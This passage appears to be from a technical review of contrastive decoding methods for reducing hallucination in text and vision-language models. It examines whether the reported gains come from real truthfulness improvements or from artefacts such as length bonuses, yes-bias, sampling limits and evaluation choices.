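In *HICD*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had checked whether the hallucinations induced by earlier methods were plausible. Their method induces errors by making selected attention heads spread their attention evenly over the text. They compare it with four other ways of inducing errors, but judge each by how much the contrast improves scores, which doesn't show whether the errors resemble natural ones.

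Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether the method works because the amateur's errors match the expert's. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia, had people check the answers, and trained a weak model on the 294 wrong ones. These should be ideal training data because they are the expert's own errors. This amateur did slightly better than one trained on 1,000 artificial errors, mainly on MC3, which suggests that each real error is worth more. But both amateurs did worse on all three measures than the base model with no training on errors. A few hundred examples may be too few, but these results are poor support for the idea that matching errors makes the method work.

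HaluEval's errors may also differ from those that models make naturally. *Chainpoll* (2023), which proposes a hallucination detector, leaves HaluEval out of its tests because the false answers poorly represent real hallucinations. In the question-answering part, false answers average 66 characters and true ones 14, so a weak model trained on the false answers could learn to write longer answers as well as wrong ones.

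*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that real errors from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also tend to be longer than correct answers, and that answer length alone detects errors about as well as some complex methods. An amateur that had learned only about length might therefore penalise some real errors without containing any information about the facts.

Some evidence from detection is more encouraging. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on artificial errors in reviews of scientific papers, then applied it to 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 real errors but also flagged 22% of the sound reviews. Artificial errors can evidently share something with natural ones, although the natural errors here were made by reviewers, and the detector had the full text to judge.

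A more direct check would count how often the contrast lowers the probability of a false word. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that, in models that process images, the contrast raised the probability of hallucinated words more often than it lowered it.

### Truth, style or tuning

The weak model in ICD differs from the expert in at least three ways. It has learned false answers, it has learned the style of HaluEval, and it lacks the chat model's tuning, part of which was meant to make the model honest. Subtracting a base model that hasn't been trained to hallucinate removes the first two differences and still gives 4.2 points of ICD's 8.7-point gain on MC1, so nearly half of that gain is possible without inducing hallucinations.

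Yang and colleagues' ablations show that the missing chat tuning can't be the whole explanation. When they built the hallucinatory comparator from the chat model instead of the base model, MC1 fell only from 50.7% to 48.4%. Training on false responses evidently helps even when the expert and the amateur start from the same model, though it could be teaching style as well as falsehood.

Style can affect the *TruthfulQA* scores because the method ranks whole answers by the ratio alone, with no plausibility limit. Suppose the expert gives a cautious true answer a log-probability of −12 and a confident false one −10. An amateur that has learned to write confident sentences might give them −20 and −13. Subtracting the amateur's values from the expert's gives 8 and 3, so the true answer ranks higher, even if the amateur has learned nothing about which claims are false. The answer options in *TruthfulQA*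 differ in form, so a decision tree can do well without the questions.

The cleanest test would train two amateurs on the same questions, with answers matched in length and style, true for one and false for the other. An ablation in *DHI* comes close. Without the change to the loss, the weak model simply learns the expanded correct answers. These are the scores, including Guo and colleagues' figures for ICD:

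| Amateur | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| Trained on false answers (ICD) | 40.5 | 69.7 | 41.3 |
| DHI with the ordinary loss | 40.5 | 70.7 | 43.0 |
| DHI with α = 0 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| Full DHI | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 |

Training the amateur on true answers worked at least as well as training it on false ones, and gave about 90% of DHI's gain on MC2 and MC3. With α = 0, the amateur gets no training on the answer words, and it still does nearly as well as ICD. The paper describes its data inconsistently, though, and one passage says the weak model was trained on 10,000 false answers. If the ablation did use true answers, then making the training answers false adds little to these scores.

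The amateur may still be untruthful. When Zhang and colleagues trained the chat model on 3,500 true biographies, its *FActScore* fell from 63.8% to 28.7%. It had declined most requests before the training, but afterward it wrote about almost everyone and made up the facts it lacked. A model can thus learn to hallucinate from true text, and its errors may be more natural than those ChatGPT writes on request. The general idea of subtracting a model that hallucinates more would then still hold, but the false examples would be unnecessary.

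Results with models trained on true responses complicate this explanation. Yang and colleagues add the predictions of such a model, which alone raises MC1 by 1.9 points, while Guo and colleagues subtract the predictions of another and MC1 rises by 2.9 points. The two models differ in their data and training, but the truth of their training examples can't explain why adding and subtracting both help.

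### Similar questions and other tasks

A trained amateur could also help because its training questions resemble the test questions. This seems unlikely to be the main reason for the *TruthfulQA* results. According to *aiXamine* (2025), HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA, a set about facts in Wikipedia, its dialogues from OpenDialKG, and its summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Zhang and colleagues found no ten-word sequence shared by HaluEval and *TruthfulQA*, though this check would miss reworded questions and questions shorter than ten words.

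Better evidence comes from changing the type of training data. ICD's MC1 was 46.3% when the amateur was trained on false answers, 46.2% on false dialogues and 45.2% on false summaries. Summaries of news articles can't have leaked answers to questions about popular misconceptions. But when Sheng and colleagues combined all three sets, MC1 fell to 41.7%, about the same as with the untrained base model, so more varied errors don't reliably make a better amateur.

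Beyond *TruthfulQA*, the results depend more on matching the training data to the task. ICD trained on false answers scored slightly below greedy decoding on all three parts of FACTOR. RCD's largest gain on FACTOR was on expert questions, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 78.8%, or 30 more correct answers out of 236. It achieved this with the training set that suited it best, but gained only two answers with all three training sets combined.

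Jiang and colleagues similarly found that LLaMA-7B's average *TruthfulQA* score still improved when they used any of seven other tasks to choose which attention heads to disrupt. On the two parts of FACTOR they tested, accuracy with heads chosen using another task stayed close to the baseline, but was more often below it than above.

Recall of plain facts improves more consistently. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding answered 46.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and every version of ICD and RCD answered between 50.5% and 51.2%. The gains on Natural Questions were two to three points. The type of false example made almost no difference to these gains. Without a test that subtracts the untrained base model, it is unclear how much the induced errors contributed.

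Yang and colleagues tested the widest range of tasks, though some of the tests are close to the training data. Their dialogue test comes from OpenDialKG, and one of their general tests comes from HaluEval itself. In the dialogue test, the model classifies responses by whether they contain a hallucination. Its accuracy rose from 45.1% to 50.2%, which is about the same as random guessing. The F1 score was 65.8%, slightly below the 66.7% that labelling every response positive would score if half the responses were positive cases.

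The results for summaries are stronger. On XSum, a set of news articles outside the training data, an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 38.8% to 73.7%. But ICD reached 70.3% and DoLa 65.1%, so most of that improvement didn't require an amateur trained to hallucinate.

The effect on general ability is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that ICD raised accuracy on ARC's science questions from 66.4% to 67.3%, while Sheng and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ARC's harder set from 54.8% to 49.8%. RCD left accuracy on the harder set almost unchanged, at 55.0%.

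## View four: the gains come from narrower sampling and shifted thresholds

On the fourth view, unlike the first three, the amateur supplies little or no information about which tokens are false, and the higher scores come from two side effects. The plausibility limit removes unlikely tokens, so random sampling produces fewer mistakes. The subtraction can also favour one kind of answer, such as "yes", whatever the question, which raises accuracy if the model previously gave that answer too rarely. The strongest evidence comes from models that describe images, because critics have tested these models with controls that isolate each side effect.

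### Contrast for models that describe images

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, which its language model processes along with the text. It may mention objects that aren't in the picture, particularly ones that usually appear alongside the objects that are, such as a fork with a dining table. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, attribute this partly to expectations learned from text. In one of their examples, adding noise to a photograph of a black banana makes the model more likely to call the banana yellow or green. Subtracting the predictions for a noisy copy of a photograph from those for the original should therefore leave more of what the model takes from the image itself.

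Three methods make an amateur out of the expert in this way:

- Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*. It leaves the image alone but adds a misleading role to the question, such as "You are a confused object detector".
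- Self-introspective decoding discards most of the visual tokens after the early layers, keeping those that received the least attention.

The usual test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. The right answer is "yes" for half of them. In one part of the test, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the "popular" part they are common objects, and in the "adversarial" part they are objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Each of three image collections, including COCO and GQA, has 9,000 questions.

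The CHAIR metric, unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name, measures hallucination in image captions. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of object mentions that are false. Lower is better for both.

### Higher accuracy with more hallucinations

Leng and colleagues' main results compare sampling with and without the contrast. On the random split of POPE for COCO, the contrast raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. An appendix repeats the test with greedy decoding, where accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.5%. The gain is therefore about two-thirds smaller with greedy decoding than with sampling.

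The remaining gain in accuracy came with an increase in hallucination. The appendix also reports precision and recall, which let us calculate the number of each kind of error. With greedy decoding, the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 31 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, which is the error POPE was designed to detect. With the contrast, it did so for about 114. Accuracy still rose because the model also recognised about 124 more of the objects that were present.

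Leng and colleagues' other ablations suggest that the plausibility limit matters more than the contrast. On the hallucination tasks of the MME benchmark, sampling alone scored 565. Contrast strengths from 0.25 to 1 gave scores between 578 and 592, while raising the limit from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 577 to 635.

### Shifting answers towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, show that visual contrast mostly changes "no" to "yes". On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding and 46.4% with visual contrast, which is closer to the correct 50%. On the adversarial GQA questions, it already answered "yes" too often with greedy decoding, at 54.0%. Visual contrast raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

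The shift towards "yes" comes from subtracting the amateur's predictions, which lean towards "no". Given the noisy images, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random COCO questions, apparently because the noise hid objects rather than causing the model to hallucinate them.

Yin and colleagues imitated the shift with two methods that have no amateur. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO, with greedy decoding throughout.

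| Questions | No contrast | Visual contrast | Self-introspective | "Yes" prompt | Close calls become "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

Averaged over the three rows, visual contrast scores 85.6%, almost no gain over greedy decoding's 85.5%. Turning close calls into "yes" answers scores 86.8%. These imitations show that a method can improve its POPE score without using any more information from the image. They don't prove that the contrastive methods work the same way, since two methods can reach similar scores by changing different answers.

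### The plausibility limit on its own

Yin and colleagues illustrate the limit with a question about whether an image contains a cell phone. The model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Sampling is therefore wrong 8.8% of the time, but a limit of 0.1 leaves "no" as the only candidate. When the probabilities are closer, both answers can remain candidates, and sampling still chooses between them at random.

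To measure the limit's effect, they sampled with it but without the subtraction. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 83.6% with plain sampling and 85.4% with the limit alone. Instruction contrast also scored 85.4%, and the two methods matched to one decimal place on the popular and adversarial questions. This undercuts Wang and colleagues' reported gains, which were also measured against sampling.

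Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the limit accounts for nearly all the gains from contrastive decoding is too strong for visual contrast. Visual contrast scored 87.8% on the random questions, a gain of 4.2 points, and the limit explains less than half of that gain. The shift towards "yes" could explain the rest, because extra "yes" answers do more harm on the adversarial questions, and there visual contrast scored 81.1%, compared with 81.8% for the limit alone.

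### Does the shift follow hallucination?

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests the mechanism more directly. For each of the 9,000 COCO questions, it computes LLaVA-1.5 7B's margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The model answers "yes" if the margin is positive. At a contrast strength of 1, contrastive decoding shifts this margin by adding the difference between the expert's margin and the amateur's. A useful method should make the shift negative when the model is about to say "yes" to an absent object, and leave correct "yes" answers unchanged.

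The model correctly said "yes" 3,453 times and hallucinated about 260 times. Bendre and colleagues ranked these answers by how strongly each method pushed them away from "yes", then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
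|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For the visual method, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so there is no evidence that the shift separates hallucinations from correct answers. The other two methods do better than chance, but neither corrects many errors. The instruction method's shifts are in the right direction but tiny compared with the median margin of 3.16. The self-introspective method raises confidence in most hallucinated answers, though it raises confidence in correct ones more.

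An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too insensitive to detect an effect. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial "oracle" shift. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to estimate whether the object was present, and lowered "yes" in proportion to the estimated chance that it was absent. This shift had an AUC of about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective method. They then added a small selective component to each method's real shift and increased it until the AUC rose above the confidence interval. For the visual method, the test could detect a component of 0.15, about one twenty-fourth of the average size of the method's own shift (3.64).

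The classifier could detect object presence from layer 8 onwards, so the expert contains the information a selective correction would need. But the amateurs contain much of it too. The instruction amateur still has the full image, and the classifier's AUC on its hidden states was 0.94. Bendre and colleagues argue that the subtraction cancels the information the expert and amateur share.

### One constant for every question

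If the contrast corrected individual hallucinations, its size would have to vary usefully between questions. Bendre and colleagues removed this variation by adding the same number to every margin. Adding 0.84 raised accuracy to 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for visual and instruction contrast, and 85.89% for self-introspective decoding.

They chose that constant using the test questions, which gives it a slight advantage. A fairer comparison replaces each method's shifts with their average, which removes the variation between questions. This raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% for visual contrast and from 85.89% to 86.43% for the self-introspective method, so the variation had been lowering their accuracy. For instruction contrast, the replacement lowered accuracy by 0.11 points.

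Bendre and colleagues' figures don't quite fit their description of the effect as a uniform shift. The visual method's shift averaged about +3.6 on questions the model answered "yes" and only +1.23 overall, so it must have averaged slightly below zero on the others. It largely reinforced the answer the model was already giving. The layer-by-layer analysis also covers only one model, from 2023, and one yes-or-no benchmark.

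### Captions and matched noise

Captions have no single threshold to shift, so here the sampling explanation matters more. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images. These are the CHAIR-S scores with a plausibility limit of 0.1:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
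| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Limit alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding does best on all three models. On the two newer ones, the limit alone beats both contrastive methods, so adding the subtraction makes those models' captions worse. On LLaVA, the only contrastive method that beats the limit is self-introspective decoding, by 1.6 points. With 500 captions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about two points, so that difference may be due to chance. Greedy decoding also came first in Yin and colleagues' caption test, where the limit alone beat visual and self-introspective contrast.

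At the limit's usual setting, sampling still differs from greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between pairs of LLaVA answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampled answers scored 0.34 against greedy ones without the limit, 0.41 with a limit of 0.1 and 0.97 with a limit of 1. A modest cut in unlikely tokens may be enough to prevent many false objects. The limit did little for LLaVA on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 image questions with answers marked by another model. Sampling scored 56.1, sampling with only the limit added scored 56.7, and greedy decoding scored 62.1.

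The last control replaces the subtraction with random noise. Bendre and colleagues recorded the adjustments that visual contrast made to LLaVA's ten most likely tokens, then replaced them with random numbers of the same mean and spread, keeping the limit in place. The noise scored 51.4 on CHAIR-S, where lower is better, compared with 57.2 for the real adjustments. Noise matched to the self-introspective method scored 51.5, compared with 51.8 for the method itself. The noise's two-point lead over the limit alone is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why noise should help. The visual method evidently gains nothing from the direction of its adjustments. They report this control only for LLaVA, and CHAIR covers only 80 types of object.

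### Evidence that some contrasts do help

Bendre and colleagues found that the contrast raises the logits of hallucinated objects more often than it lowers them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a contrast can raise a false object's logit and still help if it raises the real object's logit more. Among the ten most likely tokens, the self-introspective method raised LLaVA's logits for real objects by an average of 0.51 and lowered those for false ones by an average of 0.19. On the other two models, the average change was also higher for real objects than for false ones.

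Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference directly in *CONCOR*. They accept that the limit and a bias towards "yes" can inflate scores, so they use five-way multiple choice and read the logits before the limit applies. Each of their 2,000 main questions lists one object that is in the image and four that are not. The table shows how much each contrast raises the real object's logit relative to the false ones, how often it does so, and the accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The last method, attentional vision calibration, gives the amateur only the visual tokens with unusually high attention.

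| Method | Mean improvement | Questions improved | Accuracy, strength 1 | Accuracy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Attentional | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The visual method again shows no useful signal. The other three usually favour the real object, and increasing the strength helps the two that favour it most consistently. This varies by model, however, and on InstructBLIP 13B the instruction method favoured the real object on only 5.6% of questions.

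These accuracies come from sampling, with no greedy baseline, so narrower sampling could still explain part of the gain. The contrast can sharpen a prediction even without the limit. For example, subtracting a uniform amateur multiplies the expert's logits by 1 + β, which is the same as dividing the temperature by 1 + β. The greedy answer doesn't change, but at β = 1, an 80% preference between two options becomes 94%. The amateur adds no information, but the real object becomes more likely whenever the expert already prefers it, so sampled accuracy rises.

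In *CONCOR*'s POPE results with sampling, attentional calibration raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% of present objects and lowered false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% of absent objects. Chen and colleagues call this genuine suppression of hallucination, since a shift towards "yes" would have raised both figures. But Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and benchmark imply that plain greedy decoding gets 76.7% and 5.7%, which is better on both.

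Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared each caption word's probability with and without the image, and used the gap to predict which words were hallucinated. The signal was faint, with an AUC of 0.588 on 50 images. They contrast this with 0.380 for the entropy of the model's predictions, but reversing that ranking gives 0.620, so entropy separated the words slightly better, though in the opposite direction from the one they expected.

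### Which objections apply to text

The sampling objection applies only to comparisons with a baseline that samples. Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with greedy decoding on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, so narrower sampling can't explain those gains, and multiple-choice scoring involves no sampling. Li and colleagues' comparison with nucleus sampling is more open to this objection, but it concerned the quality of the writing rather than its truth.

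The threshold objection is more serious. In written answers to *TruthfulQA*, answering instead of declining is the closest equivalent to saying "yes". DoLa made LLaMA-33B decline far less often but also give more false answers, much as visual contrastive decoding led models to identify more real objects but also invent more. Lowering the score of "I have no comment" by a fixed amount on every question might have the same effect, and would be the text version of the constant test. A nearly uniform early layer also gives longer multiple-choice answers a bonus, which is another constant that contains no factual information.

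The original test would be easiest to repeat on StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. DoLa's accuracy gains there don't show whether it changed how often the model answers yes.

PruneCD's gain over greedy decoding on GSM8K is harder to explain by a shifted threshold, because the model reaches a numerical answer in several steps. Replacing the method's subtraction with random adjustments of the same size, under the same plausibility limit, would show whether the gain depends on what is subtracted.

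## Do the truthfulness gains survive stricter tests?

Much of the evidence that layer contrast makes models more truthful comes from the multiple-choice form of *TruthfulQA*, where a program scores ready-made answers. The results depend heavily on how the program adds up the scores. When this calculation is corrected, DoLa still helps the original LLaMA-7B but does little for most newer models.

### A bonus for longer answers

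DoLa normally ends with a softmax, which turns the contrasted scores back into probabilities. Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax for *TruthfulQA*'s multiple-choice questions, and only for those, because the results were better without it. An appendix gives LLaMA-7B's scores both ways, as percentages:

| Scoring | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
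| DoLa without the softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Leaving out the softmax accounts for half of the gain in MC2 and about 30% of the gain in MC3, but almost none of the gain in MC1.

The omission can let a nearly uniform early layer give longer answers a bonus. If the layer is exactly uniform over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the subtraction adds ln 32,000, or about 10.4, to every token's score. The ordinary scores in this example are made-up log-probabilities.

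| Answer | Tokens | Ordinary score | Contrast without softmax | Contrast with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4 | −8 | −8 + 4 × 10.4 = 33.6 | −8 |
| True | 9 | −15 | −15 + 9 × 10.4 = 78.6 | −15 |

Without the softmax, the true answer wins because it has five more tokens. A false answer of the same length would get the same bonus. The softmax removes this bonus because it cancels any constant added to every token's score. Without it, extra tokens can also lower an answer's total if they are mostly more likely in the early layer than in the final one, because such tokens have negative scores.

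Real early layers can behave much like the uniform one. *CHAIR* scored whole answers at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that, up to about the middle of the model, an answer's score depended mainly on its length in tokens.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested whether a length bonus could produce DoLa's scores without contrast. They shifted the final-layer logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them over each answer without a softmax. For LLaMA-7B, this gave an MC1 of 31.8%, an MC2 of 61.5% and an MC3 of 30.0%, while DoLa without the softmax scored 31.6%, 61.8% and 30.1%. The length bonus beat DoLa without the softmax on MC1 for all ten models tested. They chose 20 because it improved the scores most, which gives the length bonus a slight advantage, but this method doesn't use the early layers.

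*CHAIR* also tests DoLa on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Length can't affect the results because the program compares only the probabilities of the option letters. DoLa's accuracy matched that of ordinary scoring to the nearest percentage point on both tuned models, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

Another weakness of MC2 is that a method can raise LLaMA-7B's score by about five points just by weakening the model's preferences among answers. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a *TruthfulQA* question has on average 3.47 true answers and 4.12 false ones. A program that gave every answer the same score would therefore get an MC2 of roughly 46%, while LLaMA-7B ordinarily gets 40.6%.

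### Ten models with the softmax

Da Silva and colleagues then ran DoLa with the softmax on ten base models from seven families. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with the plausibility limit at 0.1, and then six values of the limit with the best range. The table gives results for the setting with the highest MC1 on *TruthfulQA* and the setting with the highest accuracy on FACTOR's news examples. They picked these settings by their scores on the test questions, which should inflate DoLa's results. Ordinary scoring is on the left of each arrow and DoLa is on the right.

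| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
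| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

LLaMA-7B improves on both benchmarks, which confirms the original result. FACTOR's options are close enough in length that a length bonus could hardly explain the gain there. Pythia improves on *TruthfulQA* but gets worse on FACTOR. None of the other eight models has a clear gain on either benchmark. One percentage point on FACTOR is about ten of the 1,036 news examples.

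The 17-point fall in MC2 for Qwen 2 72B overstates the harm from DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues chose a limit of 0.5 for this model because that limit gave DoLa its best MC1, 39.2% compared with 38.1% at the usual 0.1. At 0.1, MC2 was 59.7%, about three points below ordinary scoring. DoLa still lowered both MC1 and MC2 at every limit they tried.

The baselines for three models differ between the paper's main results and its appendix. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix gives an MC1 of 35.5% for ordinary decoding. With that baseline, DoLa would show a gain of about two points instead of a loss. But the baseline row matches one of the DoLa settings to four digits on all three measures, so it is probably a copying error.

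LLaMA-7B's gain on *TruthfulQA* depends on turning off the plausibility limit. With the limit at 0.1, the model scored 25.5% on MC1, no better than with ordinary scoring, and 44.1% on MC2. Without a limit, it scored 31.8% and 52.0%. Chuang and colleagues state that they used a limit of 0.1, but their scores with the softmax almost exactly match the replication's scores without a limit. A limit makes more sense for generating text than for scoring ready-made answers, where one unexpected word can greatly lower the total score.

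On FACTOR, LLaMA-7B gains little without the limit. Its accuracy was 62.5% with the limit at 0.1 and 58.8% without it, compared with 58.5% with ordinary decoding. This may be because the four options share most of their words, so an unexpected word usually lowers all four scores equally. As in the original experiments, the best layers also differ between the two benchmarks, and no single configuration in the search improved LLaMA-7B on both.

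A bad choice of layers can greatly reduce DoLa's accuracy. On FACTOR, Qwen 2 7B scored 67.8% when DoLa searched the lower half of its layers and 50.3% when it searched the upper half. But Mistral 7B scored about 76% with every range.

It is unclear why LLaMA-7B is different. Llama 2 7B has the same number of layers and attention heads, the same hidden size and the same vocabulary size, but it gains almost nothing. It was trained on two trillion tokens, compared with one trillion for LLaMA-7B. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that predicts where DoLa fails. They suspect that contrasting layers helps little when true and false answers gain probability at the same layer, as they do in most of these models.

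Missing softmaxes could explain some of the disagreement between papers. Sakai and colleagues reported that DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC1 by about four points. Da Silva and colleagues found no gain with the softmax and a two-point gain without it. *LayerCake* (2025) lists DoLa's MC2 for Llama 3 8B as 64.6%, close to the 63.4% that Da Silva and colleagues got without the softmax and far from the 48.8% they got with it.

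### Tuned models

The ten models in the replication are all base models, but most people use tuned ones. In *CHAIR*'s tests, DoLa lowered MC1, which measures how often a model ranks the best true answer first, from 41% to 38% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 48% to 38% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. MC2 rose from 59% to 68% for Llama and fell by a point for Mistral. Because Llama's MC2 rose while its MC1 fell, DoLa probably changed the scale of the scores or the effect of length.

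Ao Sun, who wrote *CHAIR*, later tested DoLa on written answers from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Sun tried seven versions of DoLa, including three that each subtract a fixed layer (8, 16 or 24). With each version, between 58% and 60% of the answers were both true and informative. Sun compares this with about 61% for greedy decoding and concludes that DoLa's gains on base models do not carry over.

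The comparison between DoLa and greedy decoding is unclear. Greedy decoding scored 61.1% on all 817 questions, but only 59.0% on the 100 questions in the main comparison, where DoLa scored 58.0%. The paper reports 58.0% as the best of the seven versions, although the highest score in its sweep is 60.0%. If the sweep used the same 100 questions, DoLa's results ranged from one answer fewer than greedy decoding to one answer more.

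This test is large enough to make a gain of 12 points or more, like those Chuang and colleagues reported for LLaMA, unlikely for this model, but it could easily miss a gain of a few points. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its answer, gained 12 points on the 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

Sun did not test DoLa on the full benchmark, HaluEval or TriviaQA. Sun ran the full benchmark on TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts the model's logits, and found a change of −2.0 points (95% confidence interval −4.9 to +1.1). Sun had to write a new version of DoLa because the official code doesn't run on Llama 3, so an error in that version could also have affected the results.

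Sun's experiments on measurement have wider implications, although they too used TRACE-LD:

- **Judges.** When Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers, TRACE-LD beat greedy decoding by one point. When the same judge followed a detailed rubric, TRACE-LD lost by three. With Qwen 235B as the judge, it lost by 21. The rubric alone raised greedy decoding's score from 59% to 83%.
- **Contamination.** Training data that overlapped with 27% of *TruthfulQA* gave a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 for training on HaluEval. A separate experiment with the same overlap found a loss of 1.5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.
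- **Length and refusals.** The one-point gain fell to half a point among answers of similar length, and became a loss of 2.2 points once Sun excluded refusals.
- **Noise.** Changing the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 gained two points on the 100 questions, more than TRACE-LD did.

DoLa involves no training, so contamination can't explain its gains. Contamination is a greater concern for methods that use *TruthfulQA* labels, such as PruneCD. The choice of judge matters for every method that changes how answers are written, and most layer-contrast papers rely on one judge or one pair.

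Some changes to the prompt had much larger effects. When Sun asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, its TruthfulQA score rose from 61% to 73% on 200 questions, and its TriviaQA score rose from 75.6% to 81.2%. A version of the prompt that kept the answers short scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, so the gain didn't come from longer answers. Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason first left its TruthfulQA score almost unchanged but raised its TriviaQA score by 16 points.

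### Truth gained by caution

A model can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. When Sun raised the strength of ordinary contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Tuning for truth alone would therefore select the strongest contrast, which gives the fewest answers that are both true and informative.

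The sweep and the main comparison probably used different questions or different instructions for the judge. The weakest contrast in the sweep, 0.1, scored 84% for truth, compared with 66% for greedy decoding in the main comparison, and a contrast of 0.1 seems too mild to explain that gap. The same difference in setup may also explain why the weakest contrast beat the 59% that greedy decoding scored in the main comparison.

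The same trade-off appears in Chuang and colleagues' results when they subtract LLaMA-7B from larger models. At 33B, the subtraction raised the share of true answers from 62.5% to 81.5% and the share of refusals from 38.1% to 62.7%. At 65B, true answers rose from 50.2% to 75.0% and refusals from 19.1% to 44.6%. In both cases, refusals rose at least as much as true answers.

If every refusal counts as true, subtracting the refusals in their figures from both the true answers and the total gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the questions the model attempted. For LLaMA-33B with ordinary decoding, this is (62.5 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or 39%.

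| Model | Ordinary decoding | LLaMA-7B subtracted | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28% | – | 42% |
| 13B | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| 33B | 39% | 50% | 53% |
| 65B | 38% | 55% | 52% |

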